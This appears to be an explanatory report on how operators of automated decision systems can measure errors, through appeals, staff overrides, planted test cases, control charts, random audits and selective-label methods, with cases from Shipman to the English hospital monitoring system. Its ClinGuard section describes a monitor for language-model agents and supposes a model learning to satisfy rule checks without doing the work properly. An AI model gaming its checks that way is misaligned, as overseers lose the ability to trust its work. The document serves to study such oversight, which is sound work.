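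TikTok and Meta users challenged 16 million removals in the second half of 2024, and 35% of the challenges succeeded, according to a Commission spokesperson quoted in PPC Land's *European Commission dismisses censorship claims around Digital Services Act*. The difference between this figure and the later 30% does not show that moderation improved, because the 35% covers removals at two companies and the 30% covers all kinds of moderation decisions.

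TikTok's own account of its accuracy seems to come from another world. Later checks confirmed 97.6% of its automated decisions in the second half of 2025, according to the trade publication Global Dating Insights. An error rate of 2.4% is compatible with a 30% appeal success rate, but only if users with wrongly removed posts are about 17 times as likely to appeal as the others. They might be, since someone who posts spam in bulk has little reason to argue about each removal. Otherwise, the checks are too lenient or the people deciding appeals are too generous. (The 30% also includes platforms other than TikTok.)

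Users who are still unhappy can turn to an independent dispute body, such as Appeals Centre Europe in Dublin. According to its *Transparency Report* (2026), "overturn" there means only that the centre disagrees with the platform, which does not have to follow the ruling, so an overturned decision may still stand.

The centre made more than 10,000 decisions between April 2025 and March 2026, but platforms supplied the disputed content in just under 3,000 of these cases, according to the German news report *Plattformen schludern bei Hassrede und Accountsperren*. The centre disagreed with the platform in 59% of those cases. The user won by default in the other 7,000 or so, and counting these defaults raises the overturn rate to about 88%. The headline figure in the centre's first report, which included defaults, was that more than three-quarters of decisions went against the platform, according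 to TechBuzz Ireland's *Appeals Centre Europe’s First Transparency Report Shines Light on Social Media Mistakes*.

Complaints about suspended accounts show how much the defaults matter. Meta supplied the necessary content for fewer than 100 of more than 4,600 eligible complaints about Facebook and Instagram suspensions. Users would win nearly all of these complaints by default, but the centre sided with the user in only about a third of the suspensions it could examine. Those cases may not be typical, because Meta may have sent the content mainly where it expected to win.

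The 59% rate also combines two opposite errors. The centre found that platforms had decided wrongly in 63% of the cases where they left content up and 52% of the cases where they removed it. A platform that became stricter could wrongly leave up less content and wrongly remove more, without much change in the combined rate.

The number of disputes depends heavily on publicity. In *The DSA's Sleeping Giant is Waking Up* (Hughes, 2026), the centre's chief executive recalls that it received 23 disputes on its first day in November 2024 and 128, its highest daily number from individuals, on the day it launched its second report. According to Courthouse News, the centre received nine times as many eligible cases in March 2026 as in April 2025, an increase that worse moderation is unlikely to explain by itself.

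### When staff almost never disagree

Staff review doesn't depend on people coming forward, but it does depend on the reviewers noticing mistakes and being willing to correct them. The staff override rate also includes correct decisions that reviewers change by mistake:

override rate = error rate × share of errors corrected + (1 − error rate) × share of correct decisions changed

The override rate can fall while the system makes more errors, if reviewers also catch a smaller share of them. Suppose 5% of the examined decisions are wrong, and reviewers correct 90% of the errors and change 1% of the correct decisions. The override rate is then about 5.5%. If the errors double to 10% but tired reviewers now correct only 40% of them, the override rate falls slightly, to 4.9%.

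Spanish police use a system called VioGén to assess the risk of domestic violence. An external audit found that officers followed its recommendations in 95% of cases, according to *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), a paper by the European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees how EU institutions handle personal data. That figure alone doesn't show how often the recommendations were wrong. Assuming the officers overrode no correct recommendations, 5% were wrong if they caught every mistake, and 20% were wrong if they caught only a quarter.

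Reviewers probably miss mistakes because of automation bias, the tendency to accept a computer's suggestion and overlook evidence against it. In an experiment that EDPS describes, 27 radiologists assessed 50 mammograms with suggestions from an AI system. Their accuracy fell significantly when the suggestions were wrong, even among experienced radiologists. In another experiment, 220 clinicians chose antidepressants for patients in written case descriptions. Wrong recommendations made their choices less accurate when accompanied by limited but easy-to-understand explanations. Adding a short explanation to each decision could therefore lower the override rate by making errors more convincing.

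Neither experiment gives a percentage that an insurer could apply to its own staff. Real reviewers may do worse because they see fewer obvious failures, and the EDPS notes that vigilance declines when errors are rare. They may do better when they have a full file and can call the patient's doctor.

Some reviewers notice an error but don't correct it. Between 2014 and 2019, Polish job centres used an algorithm to sort unemployed people into categories that determined how much help they got. Advisers could override it, but some local managers discouraged or banned overrides because they feared scrutiny from their superiors. In Australia's Robodebt scheme, which matched tax and welfare data to claim back benefits, performance targets rewarded staff for the number of debt notices they issued, and many staff processed notices without proper review. A low override rate in either place would have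 reflected the managers' instructions at least as much as the algorithm's accuracy.

Not every override corrects a mistake. The EDPS reports on a study of 1,400 professionals in recruitment and lending. Some received recommendations from an AI system designed to reduce bias, and others from one that was not. They were no more likely to follow the fair recommendations than the unfair ones, and they tended to put their company's interests ahead of fairness. Bank staff who often overrule a lending system may therefore be correcting unfair refusals or adding new ones.

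### Better ways to measure overrides

The most direct fix is to calculate the override rate on randomly chosen cases. The insurer could have experienced staff decide 100 random denials afresh each day. Provided they recognise the errors, they would find on average five wrong denials on an ordinary day and ten after the fault, regardless of who appeals or how long the form is. EDPS suggests that reviewers record their own judgment before they see the system's, so that it can't influence them. It also warns that reviewers of a sample usually see a decision after it has taken effect, and may miss errors that affect only a small group. If the insurer's staff review the sample before the refusal letters go out, at least those 100 patients get a proper review. Finding wrong payments requires a separate random sample of approved claims, since they never appear among the denials.

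Planted cases with known answers show whether reviewers would notice an error. Airport security has long had a version called Threat Image Projection, which inserts pictures of fictional threats into the X-ray images that screeners examine and tells them at once whether they caught each one. An insurer could do the same with invented claims, as long as nobody sends the resulting letters. The results also make the ordinary staff override rate more useful, because the insurer can turn the earlier formula around:

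error rate = (override rate − share of correct decisions changed) ÷ (share of errors corrected − share of correct decisions changed)

Suppose staff correct 20 of 50 planted errors, or 40%, and change 1% of the planted correct decisions. If the override rate is 4.9%, the estimated error rate is (4.9 − 1) ÷ (40 − 1), or 10%. With only 50 planted errors, the true share of errors that staff correct could be anywhere from about 26% to 54%. The error rate would then be between 7% and 16%, still clearly worse than the usual 5%.

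Testing staff with planted errors works only if those errors are about as hard to spot as real ones. An operator will plant the kinds of mistakes it already knows about. If staff learn to recognise the planted claims, for example because the invented patients all have the same postcode, they will score well on the test and may go on missing real errors.

Time per review is easier to measure, but it is much better at ruling out a proper review than at confirming one. Nobody can assess a medical file in Cigna's 1.2 seconds, but a reviewer who leaves a file open for five minutes may not be reading it. Averages can hide rushed reviews. If a doctor approves 90 refusals in one second each and spends five minutes on each of another ten, the average is about 31 seconds. The insurer would do better to count the reviews that took less time than it takes to open the file and read it. The right minimum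 depends on the task. For example, the EDPS points out that checking whether a picture shows a person driving takes less time than judging whether that person is committing an offence.

Operators should track how many people appeal as well as how many succeed. In the insurer's example, the success rate falls to 18% both when the form gets harder and when more rightly denied patients appeal, but daily appeals fall to 100 in the first case and rise to 210 in the second. A drop from 115 appeals to 100 could be chance on a single day, but that is unlikely if it lasts for weeks. The insurer should also match each appeal to the week of the original denial. If appeals usually arrive a month later and denials suddenly double, dividing this week's appeals by this week's denials would make the appeal rate appear to halve, even though patients are as likely to appeal as before.

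A record of changes to the appeal process would explain some of the movements in the override rate. In October 2025 the European Commission made a preliminary finding that Facebook and Instagram did not appear to let users explain their appeals or attach evidence, according to Slaughter and May's *Commission makes preliminary finding that TikTok and Meta may have breached DSA*. Meta has since made a binding commitment to add a text box and let users attach up to three files. It has four months from 30 November 2026 to do so, according to The Brussels Times' *EU forces Meta to streamline challenges to Facebook and Instagram moderation*. If more people then appeal and more of them win, Meta's reversal figures for 2027 could rise sharply even if it makes no more moderation errors than before.

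## How is a threshold set so that it trips in time but not too often?

The hypothetical insurer denies 2,000 of its 20,000 claims on an ordinary day and stops its system when the share reaches 12%, or 2,400 denials. A sensible threshold depends on how much the daily number varies when nothing is wrong. If every claim has the same independent 10% chance of denial, the standard deviation, which measures the typical distance from the average, is √(20,000 × 0.1 × 0.9), or about 42 denials. The threshold is then more than nine standard deviations above the average, so chance would practically never trip it, but a fault that caused 200 wrongful denials a day could go undetected by it for years.

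A lower threshold would catch faults sooner but cause more false alarms, and each false alarm might hold up a day's 20,000 claims. Every threshold involves this tradeoff, but some control charts detect faults much sooner than others at the same rate of false alarms.

### Single readings and running totals

The simplest chart, developed by the American engineer Walter Shewhart in the 1920s, trips when a reading is more than three standard deviations from the baseline. For the insurer, the upper limit is 2,127 denials. In the earlier example, a faulty update at noon caused 20 wrongful denials an hour, and the 12% tripwire did not trip at the first midnight because the day's total was only 2,240. A Shewhart chart would have tripped that night and cut wrongful denials from 840 to 360.

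The chart takes much longer to detect a smaller fault. Suppose an update causes 60 wrongful denials a day, raising the average to 2,060, or 1.4 standard deviations above normal. The total then passes 2,127 only when chance adds another 67 or so, which happens about one day in 18. On the other days the total is usually higher than normal but doesn't pass 2,127, and the chart doesn't carry that information over to the next day.

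A cumulative sum, or CUSUM, keeps that evidence. The British statistician E. S. Page introduced it in 1954. The version for detecting a rise is:

C_t = max(0, C_(t−1) + z_t − k)

Here z_t is today's distance from the baseline in standard deviations, and C_t is the running total, which starts at zero. The chart trips when C_t exceeds a limit, h. Subtracting k every day keeps ordinary variation from building up. The total can't fall below zero, so a good month doesn't offset a later bad week.

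With k = 0.5 and h = 5, a day with 2,060 denials adds 1.41 − 0.5 = 0.91 to the total. If every day had exactly 2,060 denials, the total would pass 5 on the sixth day, but the Shewhart chart would never trip.

Statisticians compare such charts by their average run length, the average number of readings before a chart trips. It should be long when nothing is wrong and short when there is a fault. For the insurer's daily figure, the average run lengths are:

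| Tripwire on daily denials | No fault | Rise to 2,060 | Rise to 2,170 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above 2,085 (2 standard deviations) | 44 days | 3.6 days | 1.0 day |
| Above 2,127 (3 standard deviations) | 2 years | 18 days | 1.2 days |
| Above 2,170 (4 standard deviations) | 86 years | 206 days | 2.0 days |
| Cumulative sum, k = 0.5 and h = 5 | 2.5 years | 6 days | 2.0 days |

The cumulative sum detects the smaller fault in a third of the time that the three-sigma (three-standard-deviation) limit takes, with slightly fewer false alarms. The fault causes about 370 wrongful denials before the cumulative sum detects it, compared with 1,060 before the three-sigma limit does. The three-sigma limit is a little faster when the jump is large, so many operators run both charts on the same figure.

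The table also shows that moving the single limit from three standard deviations to two would prevent about 850 wrongful denials each time the smaller fault occurred, but would cause about eight more false alarms a year. If the fault happens once a year, each extra false alarm corresponds to about 110 wrongful denials prevented, and the insurer has to decide whether that is worth holding up one day's claims. It can't settle that with statistics, and the answer would change if a false alarm only sent an engineer to investigate.

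These are averages, and individual cases vary widely. About one time in ten, the three-sigma limit takes more than 40 days to detect the smaller fault.

### Choosing k and h

The value of k determines which size of fault the chart detects best. In *Statistical Process Control*, a university lecture, Bourazas (2026) recommends setting k to half the shift the operator wants to detect. For the insurer's rise of 1.4 standard deviations, k would be 0.7. The choice isn't critical, since at the same rate of false alarms, the chart would trip only a few hours earlier on average with k = 0.7 than with k = 0.5.

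The limit h then sets the rate of false alarms. A good approximation, which Bourazas credits to David Siegmund, is:

average run length ≈ (e^(2kb) − 2kb − 1) ÷ 2k², where b = h + 1.166

With k = 0.5 and h = 5, this gives 938 days between false alarms, against an exact value of 931. To estimate the time to detect a fault, the operator replaces k with k minus the size of the fault, here 0.5 − 1.41 = −0.91, and gets about six days.

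Under the formula, the time between false alarms grows exponentially with h, while the time to detect a fault grows only linearly. Raising h from 5 to 9 makes false alarms more than 50 times rarer and delays detection of the smaller fault by only about four days.

This makes hourly checks practical. In one hour the insurer makes about 83 denials, with a standard deviation of just under 9, so 20 extra wrongful denials raise the count by 2.3 standard deviations. An hourly three-sigma limit would raise a false alarm about once a month. A cumulative sum with h = 9 would raise one about every six years and would detect the noon fault between five and six hours after it began, well before the midnight check. These figures hold if claims arrive evenly through the day, or if the insurer compares each hour with the same hour on earlier days.

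### When an operator monitors fifty figures

Most operators monitor more than one figure. An insurer that tracks the number of decisions, the share denied and the average payment for each product and region might have 50 charts. With limits three standard deviations above and below the mean, each chart for a healthy system gives a false alarm about once in 370 days. Fifty independent charts therefore give 50/370, or 0.135, false alarms a day, which is about one a week.

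Staff who investigate a false alarm every week will probably take the next alarm less seriously. Widening all the limits to four standard deviations would cut false alarms to about one every ten months, but each chart would take 206 days to detect the insurer's smaller fault. Fifty cumulative sums that detect rises, with h set to about 9, would together produce one false alarm in nearly three years, and each would still detect that fault in ten or eleven days.

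In practice, the figures are seldom independent. A faulty update that raises denials in every region trips 20 charts at once, and a holiday can do the same. An operator can save time by grouping alarms that begin together before assigning anyone to investigate them.

### Where the simple calculation goes wrong

The standard deviation of 42 is right only if nothing varies except chance. But the mix of clinics changes from day to day, a flu wave brings different claims, and staff at a large employer all submit their receipts on the same afternoon. Statisticians call this extra variation overdispersion. Suppose the insurer's records show a true standard deviation of 80. A limit of 2,127 is then only 1.6 standard deviations above normal, and the chart produces a false alarm about every 18 days instead of every two years. The insurer can fix this by calculating the standard deviation from past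 data, but the cumulative sum then takes about 17 days to detect the smaller fault instead of six.

Overdispersion matters more for large operators. If a system makes two million decisions a day and denies 10% of them, the simple formula gives a standard deviation of 424 denials, or about 0.2% of the daily total. Almost any ordinary change in the business would shift the daily count by more than three times that.

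Successive days also resemble each other, so a chart that treats them as independent counts the same busy spell several times. In Bourazas's example, a cumulative sum designed to go 200 readings between false alarms goes only 38 if the correlation between one reading and the next is 0.5. The standard remedy is to forecast each reading from the previous ones and chart the forecast errors.

Comparing Mondays with Mondays removes weekly cycles, but it leaves only one new reading a week for each baseline, and a baseline from too few readings can be inaccurate by chance. An average over eight ordinary days is typically off by about 15 denials, or 0.35 standard deviations. If it is too low by that much, every later day looks slightly high, and the cumulative sum trips about every 11 weeks with nothing wrong. *Statistical methods for healthcare regulation* (Spiegelhalter, Sherlaw-Johnson and colleagues,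 2012) describes a similar mistake in the English health service's targets for MRSA, an infection that resists many antibiotics. The government set each hospital trust's target by its number of cases in one year, 2003–04. The trust in Taunton and Somerset had recorded 37 cases the year before but happened to have only 23 in the baseline year. It then had 40, 41 and 38, and missed its target three years running. Averaging several years would have given it a fairer baseline.

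Small counts need different limits. If a clinic normally has two denials a day, three standard deviations above that is about 6.2. Chance alone produces seven or more denials about once in 220 days, over three times as often as the usual calculation predicts. The lower limit is below zero, so a complete stop in denials would never trip the chart. An operator can correct the upper limit by calculating it from exact probabilities for counts. They can also pool several small groups, although pooling can hide a fault that affects only one of them.

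Appeals are too slow for an early alarm, and waiting for all of them to finish would delay a chart of reversed denials further. The operator can instead compare denials at the same age, for example by the share reversed within 14 days, though this misses slower appeals. It helps to chart both denials and reversals, because denials show a problem sooner and reversals are a closer measure of wrongful denials.

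### Looking at the data every day

An ordinary statistical test is meant to be run once, after the data are collected. At the 5% level, it then gives a false alarm one time in 20. If a manager instead repeats the test every week on all the data so far, the chance of at least one false alarm rises to about 19% after ten tests and approaches certainty with enough of them. Spiegelhalter and Best (2004), in *Shipman's statistical legacy*, explain that statisticians developed methods for this problem during the Second World War, while checking armaments coming off production lines.

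A newer family of tests stays valid no matter how often people check the results or when they stop. In the insurer's audit of 100 random denials a day, 5% are normally wrong, and the insurer wants to know if the share has risen to 10%. The test starts with a score of 1. Each wrong denial doubles the score, because wrong denials are twice as likely at 10% as at 5%. Each correct denial multiplies it by 0.90/0.95, or about 0.947. If the true share is still 5%, the average multiplier is 0.05 × 2 + 0.95 × 0.947 = 1, so the score does not rise on average. A theorem by the mathematician Jean Ville then guarantees that the chance of the score ever reaching 20 is at most 1 in 20, even if the insurer checks it after each denial for ten years.

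If the share is 10% from the start, the score reaches 20 after roughly 150 audited denials, on the second day. The test is much slower when the fault begins later. After 30 ordinary days, the score has typically shrunk to almost nothing, and it would then need about 26 days to reach 20.

The cumulative sum solves this by limiting how far the score can shrink. It is exactly the logarithm of the score, reset to zero whenever it becomes negative, as Bourazas's general formula shows. The guarantee is weaker, however, because a chart that keeps restarting will eventually give a false alarm. Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo (2023), in *E-detectors*, start a new test at every reading and combine the scores, which guarantees a minimum average time between false alarms without assuming that the data are normally distributed.

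Researchers have applied these tests to machine-learning models in use. *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts* (Podkopaev and Ramdas, 2022) describes a test of whether a model's error rate has risen by more than a tolerance the operator chooses. Changes in the incoming cases don't matter if the model still handles them well. This method needs the correct answers, which an insurer would have only for audited claims. *Sequential Harmful Shift Detection Without Labels* (Amoukou and colleagues, 2024) describes using a second model to estimate the errors instead. This removes the wait for correct answers, but the second model may fail on the same unfamiliar cases as the first. *WATCH* (Prinster and colleagues, 2025) proposes tests that adapt to mild changes in the incoming cases and raise an alarm at more serious ones. The evidence for all three methods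 comes mainly from experiments on existing datasets, which reveal little about how staff would cope with the alarms.

### Would a chart have caught Harold Shipman?

Harold Shipman, a family doctor in the north of England, murdered more than 200 of his patients, most of them elderly women. The police arrested him in 1998 after he forged a will. A public inquiry then asked whether anyone could have noticed sooner from the number of deaths, and statisticians applied cumulative charts to the old records.

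Spiegelhalter, Grigg and colleagues (2003), in *Risk-adjusted sequential probability ratio tests*, found that a chart for Shipman's patients aged 65 and over could have signalled in 1985 or only in 1997, depending on the data and the doctors he was compared with. Spiegelhalter and Best use the earlier date, at the end of 1985. The inquiry attributed 215 confirmed and 45 probable murders to Shipman, and 64 of those patients had died by the end of 1985. An alarm that someone believed and acted on could therefore have saved up to 196 people. But nobody was collecting death rates for individual doctors at the time, so this alarm was possible only in theory.

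The inquiry also asked how many innocent doctors such a system would flag. In *Following Shipman*, Aylin, Best and colleagues (2003) ran charts on 1,009 family doctors for 1993 to 1999, allowing for overdispersion and for the large number of charts. With a threshold designed to detect a rise of two standard deviations, they calculated a 97% chance of detection and a 5% false-alarm rate. The charts flagged 33 doctors, including Shipman. A stricter version, designed to detect a rise of four standard deviations, flagged 12, also including Shipman. According to a witness statement to the Thirlwall Inquiry, a later public inquiry into baby deaths at an English hospital, the stricter version would have flagged him about 18 months before anyone raised concerns.

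Most of the other doctors had more deaths because of the kind of patients they treated. Many of the deaths among the 11 doctors in the stricter version were in care homes, which probably explains their figures. Aylin and colleagues attribute most of the additional alarms in the wider version to similar causes and to poor data. The calculated false-alarm rate did not cover this problem because it includes only alarms caused by chance. These doctors did have high death rates, and the records contained too little about their patients to show why. Even after adjusting for age, death rates varied more than 30-fold between doctors.

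The sample was known to include a murderer, so finding one among 12 flagged doctors overstates how well the charts would work as a screening test. England and Wales had about 27,000 family doctors. At the same rates, the stricter charts would flag about 320 of them over seven years and the wider ones about 880, probably with no other serial murderer among them. Spiegelhalter and Best thought monitoring feasible, but only as a screening tool that leads to a cautious investigation in several stages. That seems right, because an alarm that could have saved many of Shipman's patients would also have been a serious accusation against a doctor who looked after a nursing home.

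### Two hundred thousand charts

In 2007, England's health service regulator began using cumulative sums to monitor hospital deaths. With about 1,200 patient groups in each of 160 hospital trusts, there were nearly 200,000 possible charts, although the regulator merged some rare conditions into larger groups.

With so many charts, thresholds high enough to prevent all false alarms would miss real problems. Spiegelhalter and colleagues instead control the false discovery rate, the share of alarms that are false. They illustrate the difference with HealthGrades, an American company that rates hospitals. Its limits were so narrow that about 5% of ordinary hospitals would have received the worst rating by chance and another 5% the best. Between 10% and 15% of hospitals actually received each rating, so probably a third to a half of these ratings were due to chance.

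The regulator could keep false alarms below 10% of all alarms by recalculating its thresholds as new data arrived. This proved hard to explain to a general audience, because a hospital with unchanged figures might trip the chart one quarter and not the next. The calculated thresholds were usually near a probability of 1 in 1,000, so the regulator fixed them there. An insurer with many clinics could do the same, as long as it repeats the calculation from time to time.

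The system produced about 30 alerts a quarter, few enough for people to examine each one. Of 85 alerts between August 2007 and July 2008, the regulator pursued 42 with the hospitals and set aside the rest after checking for errors in the records, differences between patients and similar explanations. In 2009–10, about 30% of the alerts it handled led a hospital to adopt an improvement plan. These figures are better evidence than the Shipman studies, because the charts were in use and people had to respond to them. They are still only indirect evidence of accuracy, since a hospital may agree to a plan after a false alarm and nobody knows how many problems the charts missed.

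The trust at Mid Staffordshire, where an investigation later found sustained excess deaths, had been triggering alerts since mid-2007. Spiegelhalter and colleagues reconstruct the charts for its stroke patients with a warning limit at h = 3 and an alarm limit at h = 5. The warning would have come in the third quarter of 2007 and the alarm in the first quarter of 2008. The researchers also compare the trust with its own past and with other trusts. Both comparisons would have worked here, but a hospital that had always had too many deaths would look normal compared with its own past.

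### ClinGuard, a design from October 2026

Hospitals are now considering similar charts for AI systems. *ClinGuard* (Wu, Nagori and colleagues, 2026) describes a control layer for language models that handle administrative work, such as finding a nursing facility for a patient leaving hospital. Fixed rules check each proposed action before it takes effect. A separate monitor applies a cumulative sum to population figures, including differences between patient groups and changes in the incoming cases.

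The baseline comes from a period in shadow mode, in which the system drafts actions but does not carry them out. When a chart trips, the circuit breaker can require human approval for low-risk tasks the system had been doing alone, or return the system to shadow mode. Stopping an action already under way requires a signal about that particular action, such as a failed delivery, rather than a population chart. The monitor also raises an alarm if the rules approve every proposal and nobody has recently changed the policy, since the model might have learned to satisfy the checks without doing the work properly.

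The hospital sets a new baseline whenever it changes the model, the policies or the workflow. This avoids false alarms after a harmless update. But if the update causes a fault, as one did at Knight Capital, the new baseline could treat that fault as normal. ClinGuard requires tests on stored cases before any change, which should catch some of these faults. Comparing the new baseline with the old one would be a useful extra check.

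Nobody has yet used ClinGuard in live care. In bench tests, Wu and colleagues inserted five kinds of error into proposed actions. The rules caught 91% of 1,000 errors in artificial patient records and 87% of 500 in records from a real hospital. These results cover only the checks on individual actions, not the cumulative sums. A breaker that responds to a high rate of rejected actions took less than half a millisecond to act once triggered, but the wait for enough evidence in a population chart is far longer. No proposal in the tests reached approval, partly because the records lacked required forms, so the tests can't show how often the breaker would interrupt a system that was working well.

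Wu and colleagues plan a randomized trial at Duke University's hospitals, where units will switch from usual care to ClinGuard at different times. Each unit will start in shadow mode, then move to a stage where a person approves every action that leaves the hospital. The trial could show how often the charts trip under real conditions, but it would not test them on actions that nobody reviews.

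## How many unflagged decisions must be audited, and what do such audits find?

The hypothetical insurer pays 18,000 claims a day without anyone reading them. It needs a shadow audit of randomly chosen files to find out how many of these payments it never owed, because charts and complaints can't show this.

If staff audited only the files that looked suspicious, they would learn only about the kinds of mistakes they already knew to look for. Medical researchers call the resulting distortion verification bias. Suppose 100 of 10,000 people have a disease. A test flags 300 people, including 60 of the 100, and doctors perform biopsies only on those 300. They find 60 cases, so the test appears to catch every case when it misses 40. If the doctors also examined a random tenth of the 9,700 people with a negative result, they would find about four more cases. Multiplying that count by ten would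 give a fair estimate of the number of cases the test missed.

### What a clean sample rules out

Suppose experts read 300 randomly chosen paid claims and find nothing wrong. If 1% of all payments were wrong, the chance of a clean sample would be 0.99^300, or about 5%. An error rate much above 1% is therefore unlikely, but anything below that remains plausible. For other sample sizes, statisticians use the rule of three:

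highest plausible error rate after n cases without an error ≈ 3/n

The confidence level is 95%, and the 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. For the insurer, 1% of 18,000 is 180 wrong payments a day, so even after an audit that finds no errors, it could be making more mistakes among its payments than the 100 it makes among its denials.

| Paid claims audited, none wrong | Wrong payments a day that remain plausible | Chance that the sample contains a fault affecting 1 claim in 10,000 |
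|---|---|---|
| 100 | up to 540 | 1% |
| 300 | up to 180 | 3% |
| 1,000 | up to 54 | 10% |
| 3,000 | up to 18 | 26% |

A fault that affects one in 10,000 paid claims causes about two wrong payments a day. If the insurer audits 300 claims a day, it would need 100 days for a 95% chance of finding at least one of these errors. That delay is acceptable if each error costs $200, but not if a single error could kill someone.

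The number of claims audited matters far more than their share of all claims. A random sample of 300 claims is about as informative for an insurer that pays 18 million claims as for one that pays 18,000. Auditing 1% of decisions therefore gives a small operator too little information, since an insurer that pays 500 claims a day would review only five of them.

Reading 300 files a day at 20 minutes each takes 100 hours, or about 13 full-time reviewers. Many operators would spread the same sample over a week. Pooling five clean daily samples of 300 lowers the upper limit on the error rate to 0.2%, or 36 wrong payments a day, but this works only if the error rate was the same on all five days. If a fault began on Friday morning, only Friday's 300 claims could reveal it.

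The experts usually find errors. If six of the 300 payments are wrong, the best estimate is that 2% of all payments are wrong, or 360 a day. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.7% to 4.3%, or roughly 130 to 770 a day. Halving the interval's width takes about four times as many audits. If the experts found 60 errors in 3,000 payments, the estimate would still be 360 a day, give or take about 90.

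### The share of bad claims that the system catches

Lawyers have a similar problem when they use software to search for evidence. In an American lawsuit, each side has to hand over relevant documents, and software may sort a million files into those that look relevant and those that don't. Lawyers check the second pile by reading a random sample of it. They call this check an elusion test, and they call the share of documents in that pile that are relevant the elusion rate.

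The insurer's elusion rate is 2%, which sounds low, but it also needs to know how many bad claims it stopped:

share caught = bad claims denied ÷ (bad claims denied + elusion rate × claims paid)

The system denies 2,000 claims a day, 1,900 of them rightly, and pays about 360 that it should have denied. It therefore catches 1,900 of 2,260 bad claims, or 84%. Using the two ends of the interval for wrong payments, the share could be anywhere from 71% to 93%. (This takes the 1,900 as known. In practice the insurer would have to audit a random sample of denials as well.)

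When bad cases are rare, the elusion rate is low almost regardless of how well the system works. If only 1% of a million documents are relevant, software that discards them all finds none of the relevant ones but has an elusion rate of only 1%. The rate can also rise even if the system gets no worse. If the number of bad claims doubled and the insurer still caught 84% of them, its elusion rate would roughly double.

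### Auditing risky claims more often

Error rates usually differ between kinds of claims. In traditional Medicare in fiscal 2025, the share of money paid improperly ranged from 3.15% for hospital inpatient stays to 24.12% for medical equipment and supplies, according to CMS's *Comprehensive Error Rate Testing (CERT)*. An auditor can divide claims into groups, or strata, and sample more heavily from the riskier groups.

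Suppose 1,000 of the insurer's 18,000 paid claims are for equipment. A simple random sample of 300 would include about 17 of them. The insurer instead audits 100 equipment claims and 200 others, and finds 20 errors in the first group and two in the second. Each audited equipment claim represents 10 paid claims, and each of the others represents 85. Weighting the errors by these numbers gives an estimate of 20 × 10 + 2 × 85 = 370 wrong payments a day, or 2.1%. Without the weights, the estimate would be 22 errors in 300, or 7.3%.

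The insurer now knows that between about 13% and 29% of its equipment payments are wrong. Three errors in 17 claims would have left a range from 4% to 43%. The estimate of the overall total is only slightly more certain, because each error found among the ordinary claims still adds 85 to it. To improve that estimate, the insurer would do better to audit more ordinary claims.

Oversampling is most useful for testing how well a check detects rare errors. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (Jarmak, 2026) gives the example of a stream of 1,000 items, with 950 routine, 30 borderline and 20 defective. A proportional sample of 100 contains two defects, so missing one changes the measured detection rate by 50 percentage points. With 40 defects in the sample, missing one changes it by 2.5 points, but estimates for the whole stream then need weights to correct for the oversampling.

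Every claim should still have some chance of being audited. If nobody audits dental claims because everyone assumes they are safe, their error rate remains unknown.

A second model can make the experts' work go further. It labels every paid claim as right or wrong, and the experts check a random sample of the same claims to measure how far off its labels are. Anastasios Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced this method in 2023 under the name prediction-powered inference. With 1 for a wrong payment and 0 for a correct one, the estimate is:

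error rate = average model label for all claims + average of (expert label − model label) in the audited sample

Over ten days, the insurer pays 180,000 claims, and the model labels 2.2% of them as wrong. Experts audit 3,000 of the claims and find 60 wrong. The model labelled 65 of those 3,000 as wrong, including 50 of the experts' 60. Adding the correction of (60 − 65) ÷ 3,000, or about −0.17 percentage points, to the model's 2.2% gives an error rate of 2.03%, or about 366 wrong payments a day. The margin of error is about 59 a day, compared with 90 using the experts' audit alone. Without the model, the insurer would have to audit about 7,000 claims to get the same precision.

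The correction removes the model's bias even if the model is poor, as long as the audited claims are chosen at random. But a poor model saves no work. The model here disagreed with the experts on 25 claims. If it had disagreed with them on about 60, as many as there were errors, the insurer would have gained nothing from using it.

### When the auditors are wrong

Auditors, like staff reviewers, miss some wrong payments and fault some correct ones. Suppose 2% of payments are wrong, and the auditors notice 80% of these but also fault 1% of the correct payments. They will report about 2.6% of payments as wrong (1.6% + 0.98%), and almost two in five of their findings will be false. Even if the insurer made no wrong payments, the same auditors would report 180 a day. A second expert should therefore check every payment that the first one faults, which takes little work because there are so few.

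Errors that auditors miss are harder to deal with, because nobody has a reason to look at those files again. If auditors notice only half of the errors, a clean sample of 300 is no better evidence than a clean sample of 150 in which every error would have been caught, and the plausible number of wrong payments doubles to 360 a day.

Two experts can estimate how many errors they both missed by reading the same claims separately. Suppose the first finds 48 errors in 3,000 claims and the second finds 45, with 36 in common. The second expert found 36 of the first one's 48, or 75%. If the second expert found 75% of all errors, there are 45 ÷ 0.75 = 60 in total. The two found 57 between them, so they both missed 3. The real number is probably higher, since an invoice forged well enough to fool one expert will often fool the other.

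As with staff review, auditors should record their verdict before they see the system's. That requires putting paid and denied claims in the same queue, since auditors who read only paid claims would know what the system had decided.

Auditors should also record why they accept a payment. The inspector general of the US health department found that a contractor checking sampled Medicaid payments had not documented its reasons for the managed care payments it judged correct, according to a copy of the audit on InsuranceNewsNet. Any errors the contractor missed would have been among those payments. CMS later changed the contract to require this documentation.

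### Letting some refused cases through

An expert can read a medical file months later and decide whether the insurer owed the money, whatever the system decided. But a bank has to make a loan to learn whether the customer will repay it, as *Optimal Policies for the Homogeneous Selective Labels Problem* (2020) explains. Similarly, if a judge jails a defendant before trial, nobody can observe whether that person would have returned to court. Researchers call this the selective labels problem. *From Biased Selective Labels to Pseudo-Labels* (2024) lists examples from fields including child welfare, financial auditing and content moderation.

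A bank might try to correct for this by giving more weight to the borrowers who most resemble the people it refused. De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova (2018), in *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency*, warn that the standard corrections often fail, even when the records contain everything relevant. If the bank refuses everyone below a certain income, for example, it has no such borrowers to weight. Human decision-makers also see things that the records leave out, such as how a defendant behaves in court. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) therefore gives precise estimates only under strong assumptions about who was selected, and otherwise gives a range.

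One judge may release a defendant whom another would have detained, and *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (2023) uses such disagreements to learn about cases that some of the judges would refuse. An automated system usually applies the same rule to everyone, so replacing a hundred loan officers with one model removes this source of information. Expert opinion can also substitute for missing outcomes. *Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes* (2026) studies predictions about neurological recovery, where treatment decisions determine which patients' outcomes anyone can observe. For the uncertain cases, it relies on experts' guesses, which may be good but are not observed outcomes.

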